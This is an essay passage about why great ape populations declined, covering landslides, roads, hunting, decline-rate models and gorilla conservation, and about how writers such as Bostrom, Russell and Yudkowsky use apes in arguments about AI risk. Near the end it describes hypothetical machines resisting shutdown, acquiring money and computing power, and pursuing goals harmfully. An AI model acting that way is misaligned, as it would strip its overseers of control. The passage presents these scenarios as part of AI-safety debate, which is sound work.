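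Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme rainfall further endangers the world’s rarest great ape*, used satellite images to map more than 50,000 landslide and flood scars in the western block, where most of the orangutans live. The scars covered about 8,300 hectares, or 11.7% of the block. The University of Queensland's *Multiple threats endanger the world’s rarest great ape* reports that this area exceeds all the deforestation recorded in Batang Toru between 2000 and 2023. Using an earlier map of orangutan density, Meijaard's team estimated that 58 orangutans (range 18 to 120) had been in the areas hit.

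Nobody has counted bodies, and the press has reported only one dead orangutan. For its estimate, the team assumed that every orangutan in the path of a landslide died. It calls this a worst case but defends it because the slopes gave way suddenly and an orangutan's home range would have included many slides. If 58 did die, the species lost about 8% of its members within a week and fewer than 700 are left.

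A rapid analysis that Meijaard's team cites estimated that global warming had made such extreme rainfall in the region 9 to 50% more intense. Earlier farmers and hunters had confined the species to these steep, landslide-prone hills. Human expansion may therefore have killed some of these orangutans through fuel that people burned on other continents, although the storm might have killed many of them in a cooler climate too.

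### Local people, foreign buyers and roads

The human population of the apes' range countries grew greatly over the same decades. According to United Nations estimates, which begin in 1950, Côte d'Ivoire grew from under 3 million people to over 30 million, the Democratic Republic of the Congo from about 12 million to over 100 million, and Indonesia from about 70 million to more than 280 million. For most African range countries, human population figures for 1900 are hardly more reliable than those for the apes.

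Ape numbers appear to have fallen as nearby human populations grew, but the pattern is less clear when countries are compared. On Sumatra, human population density and forest structure were the two best predictors of where orangutans were scarce. Gabon, however, is larger than the United Kingdom and still has fewer than 3 million people, yet it lost more than half its apes in two decades. Guinea has about six times Gabon's population density, and its largest chimpanzee population showed no clear decline.

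Ebola explains part of the difference, since it killed apes in parts of Gabon where few people lived. In the Fouta Djallon, most people farm on a small scale. The Fulani, the largest group there, traditionally regard chimpanzees as the ancestors of humans and do not kill or eat them. Large numbers of people can evidently live among chimpanzees without wiping them out.

Côte d'Ivoire had the opposite combination. Kühl and colleagues blame its losses on rapid population growth, heavy immigration from the Sahel, and plantations of coffee, cacao and oil palm. These causes are hard to separate, because the plantations attracted many of the migrants. The country became the world's largest cocoa producer, mainly for export, so foreign demand helped to create the local population that cleared the forest. Legal protection made little difference where the state did not enforce it. Marahoué National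 Park had about 1,400 chimpanzees in 1990 and lost them all after settlers moved in.

Outside demand affected other apes in much the same way. The title of Voigt's study blames "global demand for natural resources" for the losses on Borneo. In eastern Congo, small-scale miners hunt for meat in forests that would otherwise have few people. The Fouta Djallon may be affected next, because it has the world's largest deposits of bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Kühl's team expected open-pit mines to spread through much of the chimpanzee habitat there within a decade. If the population now collapses, neither local beliefs nor the number of people living there will explain it.

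Demand harms apes only where people can reach them. The primatologist Crickette Sanz recalls that when her team first reached the Ndoki forest in the Republic of Congo, chimpanzees often approached out of curiosity, probably because they had never met people. The chimpanzees became wary after elephant poachers arrived (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, *Wild chimpanzees face extinction*, 2019). Köster's team adds that roads into logged or mined forest have made poaching easier and more intense. This helps explain how Gabon lost so many apes while keeping most of its trees.

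Losses therefore seem to be more closely related to access than to the size of the local population, and people usually build roads where there is something to sell. The comparisons cover only a handful of countries, which differ in many other ways, including war and disease. They suggest that the scale view works best if it counts trade and the reach of technology as well as the number of people nearby.

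### How the rates compare

The table converts the main declines to annual rates. Where a source gives only a total, the rate assumes a steady decline.

| Population | Years | Evidence | Total fall | Fall per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chimpanzees | 1900 to about 2000 | untraced baseline, later surveys | about 70% | 1.2% | Köster and colleagues |
| Bornean orangutans | 1950–2010 | published estimate | over 60% | at least 1.5% | Köster and colleagues |
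| Gabon's apes | early 1980s–2002 | nest counts | 56% | about 4% | Scientific American |
| Chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire | about 1990–2007 | repeated nest counts | 90% | about 13% | Kühl and colleagues |
| Western chimpanzees | 1990–2014 | repeated nest counts, 20 sites | 80% (disputable) | 6.5% | Kühl and colleagues |
| Western lowland gorillas | up to 2013 | nest counts | not given | 2.7% | Max Planck Institute |
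| Chimpanzees in western Tanzania | 2010–2020 | nest counts | about 22% | 2.4% | Carvalho and colleagues |
| Sumatran orangutans | 2011–2023 | repeated nest counts | 19.5% | 1.8% | Hadi and colleagues |

Large mammals as a whole declined far more slowly over the long run. Bergman's team inferred from genomes that their numbers fell by about 89% in 50,000 years, an average of 0.0044% a year. Chimpanzees declined about 270 times as fast in the twentieth century, if the usual figures are right, and western gorillas were declining about 600 times as fast.

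At the modern rate of decline of 2.7% a year, 360,000 gorillas would be reduced to a single animal in about 470 years. Even at the slower modern rate of 1.2% a year, a million chimpanzees would be gone in under 1,200 years. Apes and cognitively modern people shared some forests for 40,000 years or more, so apes cannot have declined this fast for most of that time.

Projecting the surveyed rates of decline back to 1900 narrows the dates further. If western gorillas had been declining by 2.7% a year since 1900, there would have been about 8 million of them then. For western chimpanzees, 6.5% a year implies 77 million in 1900, or more than 100 per square kilometre of their range. Both numbers are implausibly high, so the fastest declines must have begun well after 1900, probably in the second half of the century. Declines in the first half could have been much slower.

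But the contrast with the distant past is partly due to how the rates are measured. An average over a long period includes pauses and recoveries, so it will nearly always be lower than a rate measured over 20 years. At 2.7% a year, a population shrinks by 89% in about 80 years. If large mammals had declined that much in one crash and then stayed level for the rest of the 50,000 years, their average decline would still be 0.0044% a year. The genome figures are also effective population sizes, not counts of living animals.

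Some earlier declines may have been similarly fast. The modelled decline of Cross River gorillas, about 1.3% a year, was as fast as the chimpanzees' decline in the twentieth century on the usual figures. An epidemic like the one in Gabon could also have struck in any millennium. A population that lost 56% of its animals and then grew by 1% a year would recover in about 80 years, so dozens of such crashes could have happened during the long coexistence of humans and apes without leaving a clear trace in the apes' DNA.

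The recent decline stands out more for its extent and persistence than for its speed. Populations thousands of kilometres apart, on two continents, have declined within the same few decades, and very few have recovered. Mountain gorillas are the best-known exception. Separate epidemics or bursts of local hunting would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but people spreading into all these forests at once could.

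## Can a constant gap in intelligence explain a sudden decline?

Neither apes nor people became any more or less intelligent as the apes' decline sped up. Supporters of the scale view can turn this mismatch into an argument:

1. The inborn mental abilities of people and apes have hardly changed in the past 40,000 years.
2. Ape losses have changed greatly over that time.
3. Something that stays the same cannot by itself explain a change.
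4. So the gap in inborn ability cannot by itself explain why the losses grew.

The claim about inborn ability is fairly safe, since even Klein's late date for a change in the brain is at least 40,000 years ago. *The acheulean handaxe*, a paper on early stone tools, describes a problem with one earlier date, about 100,000 years ago. Signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and came back later. A mutation that has spread through a species should not come and go like this, though learned skills can.

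The claim about losses is less certain, because orangutans had already lost most of their range by the end of the ice age. But no older evidence shows so many ape populations declining at once.

The claim about constants is the most open to dispute. *Expanding the causal menu* discusses a similar problem, using a distinction from the philosopher Kenneth Waters. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and removing either would prevent it. But only the match changed just before the wood caught fire, so it was the actual difference maker. The oxygen, which was there all along, was only a potential one. In the decline of the apes, inborn intelligence resembles the oxygen, and the growth of human numbers, trade and technology resembles the match.

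### Intelligence as the root cause

Defenders of the gap view can reply that intelligence made the expansion possible. Chimpanzees lived through the same climate changes as people but never farmed. After the last ice age, people in several parts of the world began farming independently, within a few thousand years of one another. This suggests that populations with human intelligence tend to expand once conditions allow it. If so, the gap in intelligence was the root cause of the apes' decline, even though its effect came late.

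This reply is right about why people endanger gorillas and not the reverse. Intelligence is an actual difference maker there, because it differs between the two species. But it doesn't explain why gorillas declined in the twentieth century and not in the tenth, because the gap in intelligence was the same in both centuries. The two sides can therefore agree on all the facts and still name different causes, because they are answering different questions.

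The reply also shows a weakness in the argument from constants. A tap running at a constant rate will eventually make a bath overflow. Likewise, a constant level of intelligence could explain a late collapse if it kept human numbers growing.

### A model of steady growth and sudden loss

A simple model shows how. Let N be the number of apes, K the number that the forest can support, and r the rate at which apes multiply when there are few of them. People kill a share m of the apes each year. This share equals qD, where D is the number of people per square kilometre and q is the harm done per person. The yearly change in the number of apes is

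rN(1 − N/K) − qDN.

Growth and killing balance when N = K(1 − qD/r). If qD is at least as large as r, there is no such balance and the apes die out.

The table uses r = 1% a year. All its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real population.

| People per km² (D) | Harm per person (q) | Share killed each year (m) | Stable ape population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.025% | 97.5% of K |
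| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 75% of K |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 50% of K |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 25% of K |
| 4 | 0.25% | 1% | none |
| 1 | 0.75% | 0.75% | 25% of K |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | none |
| 4 | 0.025% | 0.1% | 90% of K |

Suppose there is initially one person per ten square kilometres, and human numbers double every 500 years. Over the first 1,660 years or so, the stable ape population falls from 97.5% to 75% of K, which a fieldworker might hardly notice. Over the next 1,000 years it falls to zero, even though people have not become cleverer or more violent and their growth rate has not changed.

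Actual ape numbers would lag behind these stable levels. With one person per square kilometre, an ape population slightly above its stable level takes about 90 years to fall halfway to it, and with three people per square kilometre it takes about 280. Apes could therefore still be declining long after human numbers had stopped growing, and researchers surveying them might attribute the decline to events in the wrong century.

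Raising q has the same effect as raising D. If density stays at one person per square kilometre, the apes die out if each person does four times as much harm. Better guns, a new road or a buyer for infant apes could all raise q. Clearing the forest lowers K instead. If three people per square kilometre also cleared half the forest, the apes would settle at 12.5% of their original limit instead of 25%.

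The collapse can be more abrupt if people take a fixed number of apes each year instead of a fixed share. In the model, a population grows fastest when it is half of K, by rK/4 animals a year. If K is 10,000 and r is 1%, that is 25 apes a year. Hunters who take 24 a year leave a stable population of 6,000, but if they take 26, the apes eventually die out. Extinction takes about 2,700 years at 26 a year and about 310 years at 50. Hunting for a market can resemble taking a fixed number, because buyers may pay more as apes become scarce.

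A constant gap could therefore produce a late collapse, but actual human growth was much less steady than in the example. The Population Reference Bureau's estimates imply that human numbers grew by about 0.002% a year between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Adding the Census Bureau's figures for later dates gives average rates of about 0.05% a year from then until 1 CE, roughly 0.1% from 1 CE to 1900, and about 1.3% since 1900. A constant ability that produced a constant growth rate would not explain this more than 500-fold rise, so something else must have made growth faster.

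Inborn intelligence probably matters for q, D and the growth of D, since no chimpanzee sets snares or grows crops, but it doesn't determine any of them by itself. Guns raised q and a taboo on eating apes lowers it, even though the people involved have the same kind of brain. D depends largely on how much food people can produce, and its growth over thousands of years depends on whether they keep finding ways to produce more without losing the ones they already have.

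### What grew while brains did not

Cumulative culture is the leading explanation of how people did this. The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that individuals need only fairly modest intelligence if a whole population applies it for many generations. As *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* summarises their view, people try things, copy what seems to work and pass it on, until they have techniques that no single genius could have invented.

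Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. A cook who skipped some of this work would taste nothing wrong, but the remaining cyanide could do serious harm over the years. If she relied on her own reasoning, she could easily drop the steps that matter, so copying the whole recipe is safer. Manioc is now a staple for many people who live near Africa's apes.

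*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* takes the idea further by comparing a society to a brain. It argues that an invention doesn't depend on one particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on one neuron, and it attributes large advances mainly to luck and new combinations of existing ideas.

Henrich also built a model of how population size might affect this process. In each generation, N learners copy the most skilled person they know. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. If the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of very good results, average skill changes in each generation by

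−α + β(ln N + 0.577),

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short and β how widely copies vary. A group must be large enough for its occasional successes to make up for the usual losses. If α is seven times β, it needs about 600 learners, while a harder skill, with α nine times β, needs about 4,500. Below that number, the skill decays. Henrich used the model to explain why people on Tasmania seem to have lost some of their tools after the sea cut them off from Australia.

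Critics dispute much of this. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Bentley and O'Brien's objection that the result may depend on the shape of that curve and on the assumption that learners strongly prefer the most skilled teachers. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population size matters much less when complexity is defined differently. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that some small populations have maintained very complex technology.

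Tests of whether larger populations develop better technology also conflict. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more varied and more complex tools. But in an experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over the generations when each participant had one model to learn from, and not when there were two or four. Too many examples may have overloaded people's memory. The same paper cites a review that disputes the Tasmanian case because islanders who had given up simple bone tools still made canoes and clothes.

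It is therefore uncertain how much larger populations speed up invention. The case for the scale view depends only on the safer claim that techniques accumulated while brains stayed much the same. If culture and population also reinforce each other, that would help explain why human population growth accelerated. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, groups that meet combine their inventions. Some combinations allow the land to support more people, and the larger population then sustains more techniques.

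### Comparing individuals or societies

If intelligence belongs to societies as well as to individuals, the gap between humans and chimpanzees has not been constant. Individual humans and chimpanzees differ about as much as they did 40,000 years ago, but the gap between what human societies and chimpanzee communities can do has become enormous. Chimpanzees have traditions, such as ways of cracking nuts, but these have not built up into farming or metalwork.

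The objection that a constant can't explain a change doesn't apply to the collective gap, which widened fastest at about the time great apes declined. The collective gap also partly combines the intelligence and expansion explanations, because the reach of a society's technology is part of how far it expands and depends on what that society has learned.

Scale and knowledge overlap only partly, though. A population can double by clearing more land with the same tools, without learning much. A more knowledgeable society also doesn't always do more harm. Villagers in Guinea's Fouta Djallon live in the same industrial age as the settlers who cleared forest in Côte d'Ivoire, but chimpanzees fared very differently near the two groups.

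The gap view could also become true by definition. If "intelligence" covers everything a society can do, every road and plantation counts as evidence of greater intelligence, and no decline could count against the view. To test it, researchers would need to measure collective ability separately from human numbers, land use and the damage itself.

### Species lost to few people

The scale view also has difficult cases, because small numbers of foragers helped to wipe out megafauna and perhaps orangutans. In the model, however, the number of people a species can withstand is r/q, so even a small D can be fatal if r is low or q is high. If r is 1% and each person does eight times the harm first assumed, because the animals don't flee or hunters prize them, a population dies out once there is one person for every two square kilometres.

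This saves the scale view only if we drop the claim that human expansion alone determines which species die out, because breeding rates and habits matter just as much. The view is better at explaining when a given species declines. The mental gap does account for part of the high q for unwary animals, since hunters who plan together can kill prey much stronger than themselves.

People can also use the same forest in more or less harmful ways. On Borneo, Ancrenaz and colleagues found that orangutans could survive in lightly logged forest, and that they returned to logged areas as the trees recovered. One population crashed after loggers quickly removed more than 100 cubic metres of timber per hectare. From ground surveys, the team estimated 2.23 orangutans per square kilometre in degraded forest and 1.36 in the most heavily damaged forest.

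### Gorillas among farmers

Mountain gorillas are a difficult case of the opposite kind, because their numbers grew in one of the most crowded parts of rural Africa. One of their two populations lives in the Virunga Massif, 450 square kilometres of volcanic forest where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) reports that up to 820 people per square kilometre live around it. Censuses there found 275 gorillas in 1971, 254 in 1981 and 380 in 2003. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* reports an estimated 639 to 669 by 2015–2016.

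The other population lives in Uganda's Bwindi forest. A neighbouring district has 354 people per square kilometre, according to *Lack of Rule-Adherence During Mountain Gorilla Tourism Encounters*. The last full censuses gave a total of 1,063 mountain gorillas. Preliminary results from a new census show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

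Robbins's team compared two levels of protection within the Virungas. Rangers patrolled the whole forest, with more than 20 times the global average number of staff per square kilometre, and removed over 1,500 snares a year. Some groups of gorillas had also become used to people, so guards could stay with them all day and vets could treat them. Between 1967 and 2008 these groups grew by 4.1% a year, adjusted for gorillas that moved in or out, while the other groups shrank by 0.7% a year.

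If every gorilla the vets treated had died, the guarded groups would still have grown 2.2% a year. Veterinary care therefore explains at most about 40% of the difference, and the team attributes most of the rest to better protection from poachers. The guarded groups weren't a random sample, so they may have had other advantages. The team found no sign that food supply or group size explained the difference, although the later Virunga paper suggests that vegetation may have played some part.

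In the model, this recovery requires a very low q. If r is 1%, apes can withstand 820 people per square kilometre only if each person does less than 0.0012% harm a year, about a two-hundredth of the value assumed at first. This comparison is crude, because the people live beside the forest, not in it. But the recovery shows that apes can survive near a large human population if people protect them.

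The mountain gorilla and Grauer's gorilla make a useful contrast because both are eastern gorillas and presumably face the same gap in intelligence. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that Grauer's gorillas have declined by about 60% in roughly 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. This loss is severe, though smaller than older estimates implied. Some Grauer's populations in community-run forests held steady despite the turmoil in eastern Congo.

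These differences count against any simple version of either view. Around the Virungas, the cognitive gap did not narrow and the human population did not fall, but people came to want the gorillas alive more than before and would pay more to keep them alive. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited the guarded groups in Rwanda in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million. Much of that money came from the same global economy that had pushed other apes out of their forests. A society's scale affects how much it can harm or protect apes, but which of these it does depends partly on its aims.

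### Where apes live now

The argument that a constant cannot explain a change also applies to differences between places. The gap in inborn ability between humans and apes is the same in Gabon as in Ghana, so it cannot explain why Gabon has many more apes.

Ordaz‐Németh, Sop and colleagues (2021), in *Range-wide indicators of African great ape density distribution*, tested which factors predict ape density. They combined ape estimates from 156 African survey sites with 134 places where they assumed there were no apes. The best predictor was the Human Footprint, an index that combines population density, farmland, night-time lights, roads and other infrastructure. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the index was associated with about half the ape density. Density was also lower in countries whose economies produced more than about $5 billion a year. The area of intact forest,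 rainfall in the driest month and elevation had no significant effect.

Hjalmar Kühl, the senior researcher, concludes in Scientific American's *Great Apes’ Biggest Threat Is Human Activity, Not Habitat Loss* that human activity, rather than ecology or habitat, now determines where apes live. This fits the loss of apes from forests that are still standing but now have roads and hunters. It also supports a broad version of the scale view, since the index measures land use and access as well as human population.

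The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The study tested only a few measures of ecology, and apes still can't live without forest or woodland. The team had assumed that nearly half the sites had no apes, mostly because conditions there were unsuitable. The main estimate for the Human Footprint lies just outside the range that the team got by resampling its data, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. Neighbouring sites were also more alike than the model could explain. Hunting and disease, which the team did not measure directly, probably account for some of that.

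Uganda, Rwanda and Guinea are exceptions to the general pattern, since apes there survive among many people. Scientific American attributes this to customs that forbid hunting apes in Uganda and Guinea, and to tourist-funded conservation in Uganda and Rwanda. In the model's terms, these places have a high D but a low q.

### Losing control, declining and dying out

A species can lose control of its future, meaning that another species' decisions largely determine what happens to it. It can also decline in number or go extinct. These outcomes have different dates and different evidence, but people who argue about the apes often treat them as one.

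Mountain gorillas have grown in number without regaining any control. Senckenberg warns that their gains could quickly reverse if people stopped protecting them. In the model, apes at 90% of K depend on human restraint as much as apes at 25% do, because people determine q in both cases. In *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes to policy*, Mitani, Abwe and colleagues make human control of the means to protect apes a guiding principle of their proposals.

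Apes could therefore have lost control over their survival long before they declined. The hunters who ate orangutans at Niah Cave already had power over the animals they could find. If they spared other orangutans because pigs were easier to hunt or a taboo protected apes, those orangutans survived by human choice, but this would not show up in their genomes or numbers.

The gap view explains this power over individual animals fairly well. To have power over a whole species, people also had to reach the places where it lived. A few bands of foragers could hunt out the apes in one valley, but they could not determine whether gorillas survived across the Congo Basin. People probably gained that power one forest at a time, over tens of thousands of years, and faster once guns, roads and distant buyers arrived.

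Extinction is a separate matter from decline. All seven living species of great ape have survived the past century, although many of their populations have died out. Whether a declining species goes extinct depends on how fast it breeds, whether people leave it any refuge, and whether people change their behaviour in time.

Only one of Rwanda's gorillas died from the fighting during the civil war and genocide of 1990–1994, according to Mitani and colleagues. The team's experience there suggested that both sides avoided the gorillas' forest, probably because the winner would get the income from tourism.

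## The ape comparison in arguments about AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison widely known. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but people dominate the planet because they have cleverer brains. According to the Oxford Martin School's synopsis of the book, Bostrom reasons that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, so if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, the fate of people would come to depend on the machines.

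### What the apes are supposed to show

Bostrom's claim is about control, so it would hold even if every gorilla population were growing. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) took it to mean that gorillas survive by human goodwill, and noted the tension between poachers and the people trying to protect the gorillas.

According to The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom also sometimes contrasts the histories of humans and gorillas, with humans dominating the planet and gorillas "at the edge of annihilation". This version is about extinction, so it depends on how far gorillas have declined. It fits the few remaining Cross River gorillas much better than the western lowland gorillas, which are still numerous.

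Bostrom calls the human advantage in general intelligence modest and does not think it was enough by itself. He says it compounded as each generation built on the last. A press article on the Oxford Martin School website gives sharp sticks, iron bars and guns as examples. The late decline of the apes therefore fits his argument, but it counts against expecting a small lead in intelligence to bring power at once, since people had their lead for tens of thousands of years before they could decide the fate of a whole ape species.

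Three years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky used chimpanzees to make a different point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so a machine with a superhuman brain would not become extraordinarily powerful on its own.

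Yudkowsky uses the chimpanzee mainly to test arguments. If an argument against superhuman machines would also prove that people cannot be far more capable than chimpanzees, it must be wrong. Chollet had argued that a very clever machine would not take over the world because the cleverest people do not. Yudkowsky replies that the same logic would show that no human can walk on the Moon, because the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets. All human brains have much the same design, so the differences among people are weak evidence of what other designs could do.

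This shows that large gaps in capability are possible, but not that the more capable species will harm the other. Yudkowsky does not appeal to the apes' decline.

One of Yudkowsky's examples also weakens the link between capability and brains. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, he says, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. Yet people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people today. If 500 years of learning can open such a gap, then comparing living people with chimpanzees cannot show how much of the difference comes from brains.

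Chollet had made a related point about a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have had no writing and little to learn from. Yudkowsky replies that even if discoveries must come one after another, a stronger mind could make them much faster. His main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that people pool their thinking inefficiently.

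Go and chess are unusually favourable examples, because a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. A farmer testing a new crop has to wait for the harvest, however clever the farmer is. Yudkowsky allows for some of this delay, suggesting that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster.

### Russell's gorilla problem

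The term "gorilla problem" comes from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. Russell says gorillas have essentially no future beyond what people allow them. Like Bostrom's main version, this is about losing control, although whoever controls a species can also wipe it out.

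The argument behind the problem is clearest in a later essay, Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*:

1. Intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species.
2. People will build systems with superhuman intelligence.
3. People will therefore have to retain power, forever, over systems far more powerful than they are.

Russell uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. A species can lose power in this sense without declining.

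The history of the apes is mostly relevant to the first premise, because people also needed large populations, tools and roads before they had power over whole ape species. Russell would probably accept this. On the page before he introduces the gorilla problem, he writes that people once lived hand to mouth like most animals, and that technology gradually increased their footprint as individuals and as a species. He treats intelligence as the source of that expansion, much as defenders of the gap view do.

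Expansion is also part of how Russell thinks machines could do harm. Even without being hostile, a machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire money and computing power, because these help it reach the goal. In one of his examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Many apes similarly lost their forests to farmers who wanted the land but were not hostile to apes.

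However, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by accident, some ten million years ago, and had no influence over what humans would want, whereas people will design the machines. Bostrom calls this the advantage of making the first move. Russell's proposed solution, which depends on it, is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Air Mail's *The View from Here* (2026) reports that Russell has been urging a change of approach since the 1990s and that few people listened.

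### A step that happens only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding argues that machines cannot repeat what separated people from chimpanzees. People acquired symbolic language, which lets them build and share theories, and technology that each generation improves. Vinding calls these zero-to-one steps, in which a species gains something it lacked entirely. Once a species has physics, for example, it can only improve it. Machines might develop better theories and harvest more energy, but Vinding considers these differences of degree.

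Vinding adds that the leap in ability came between early humans and people today, as culture accumulated. He concludes that writers who attribute it to individual brains will expect too much from a single machine with a better brain. He uses this argument mainly against the idea that one AI system could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world, and he says it is no reason for complacency about AI.

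The apes' history supports Vinding's account of where human power came from, but it also suggests that differences of degree can be enough to be dangerous. People had language and cumulative technology long before 1900, and the changes after that, when apes declined fastest, were mostly of degree. Exchanging a spear for a shotgun is not a zero-to-one step, but it makes a hunter much more dangerous to gorillas.

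Chess illustrates the same problem. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference d between two ratings predicts the weaker player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Vinding puts a beginner's chess rating at about 300, the best human rating ever at 2,882 and a perfect player's at perhaps 3,600. The best human is about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfection. Computers also took more than four decades to get from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. Vinding concludes that the range of human ability is wide, so machines may have less room above it than people imagine.

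A player who is 700 Elo points weaker than an opponent can expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. The room above the best human is therefore small on the scale but large enough for that human to lose almost every time. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* similarly argues that people who train seriously for competitive games end up far outside the ordinary range of skill, because they make fewer mistakes that an opponent can exploit. Games exaggerate the danger in one respect, since the weaker side in a real conflict may be able to leave or change the rules.

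Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Unlike goldfish, people can understand abstract ideas, and they can use economics, computer science and physics to reason about minds more capable than their own. This weakens the comparison with apes, which could not have discussed logging before it arrived. However, people might understand a more capable machine and still be unable to stop it, just as a chess grandmaster can often explain exactly why a computer won but could not prevent the loss.

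The premise that human power came from shared knowledge can even make machines seem more threatening, because if language gave people access to that knowledge, machines that can use language have access too. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, link human achievement to enormous communities of knowledge, which depend on language and especially on writing. They note that chatbots now seem to handle language as well as people do.

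### When people overtook chimpanzees

In the web book *Better without AI*, David Chapman objects to the comparison on grounds of timing. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave humans significant power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution, and the growth in human power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence. A reader quotes the passage in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

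The evidence supports Chapman's point about the industrial revolution, but "a few thousand years" is probably too short, given the early bows in Sri Lanka and the extinctions in Australia, which people probably helped cause. The claim is more plausible for earlier periods, since the toolmakers at Bété I may have had little more effect on the forest than its chimpanzees did.

Two participants in the LessWrong discussion disagree about what the long delay means. One asks why people took more than 100,000 years to work out how plants grow if they were so intelligent, and suggests that some other animals might have done better on an intelligence test at the time. The other replies that early *Homo sapiens* already depended on cooking, grinding and other ways of preparing food that each generation had to learn from the last. On that view, people were already on a different path from chimpanzees,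 though the results were not yet impressive.

The main reply to Chapman is that a lack of visible power does not show a lack of potential. An observer 100,000 years ago would have seen sparse groups of foragers and had little reason to expect cities. Yudkowsky parodies such an observer in his reply to Chollet. The observer argues that a chimpanzee is only one cog in its ecology, and asks why anyone would imagine a "superchimp" whose economy could outgrow the supply of chimpanzee food.

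The parody rebuts the inference that a species will never become powerful because it has not been powerful so far. But it gives no reason to think that any particular newcomer has hidden potential, and humans took a very long time to show theirs. Whether machines would take as long depends on what delayed humans.

Part of the answer is that people had little knowledge to start from and lost much of what they learned. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as another LessWrong commenter points out, and the expertise dies with its owner. An AI system could copy itself, including its skills, in seconds or minutes. Yudkowsky observes that each new person starts from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge into a brain. Machines also begin with much of what people have written down, so they can skip most of the period in which early humans left so little trace.

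Russell's 2022 essay extends this reply. World income per person grew about tenfold between 1820 and 2010, and that growth required railways, electricity, computers and many other inventions. Russell thinks general-purpose AI could bring another tenfold rise without any revolutionary inventions, because every system would have access to all human knowledge and skills and could apply existing technology on a larger scale. If so, much of the machines' power would come from their number and how widely people used them, which is closer to the scale view than to the gap view.

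These replies have limits. Another commenter doubts that a modern language model would have been much use in 1950, even with the computers and code to train it, because there was no internet for it to learn from. Machines get a fast start from what people have already learned, but they have to discover anything beyond that themselves, sometimes through slow experiments. Copies also need chips and electricity, which are part of scale just as food and land are for people.

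Chapman thinks the role of intelligence in scientific progress is mostly unknown. *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024), a Fluidity podcast episode based on one of his chapters, suggests finding out by studying what the best scientists do. This is sensible, but if nobody knows how much intelligence contributes to discovery, Chapman cannot be confident that it contributes little.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

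The LessWrong post itself tentatively makes a different objection. People are cleverer than chimpanzees and dominate them, but that is only one case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do not reshape the landscape for their own purposes. The author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a place controls the others. Human dominance over chimpanzees therefore looks like the result of crossing some threshold that no other animal has crossed. Another threshold might separate machines from people, but the author has seen no good reason to be 90% confident that it does.

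This is a strong objection to treating the gap view as a general law. It is also consistent with the extinction record, since Neanderthals died out while mice survived.

The usual reply is that a single threshold may be enough. If people became dominant because they could accumulate knowledge, machines that learn from human writing have already crossed the same threshold and would not need to cross another to compete with people. Neanderthals had probably crossed it too, and they still died out. But this reply does not show that machines will have an advantage over people or use it against them.

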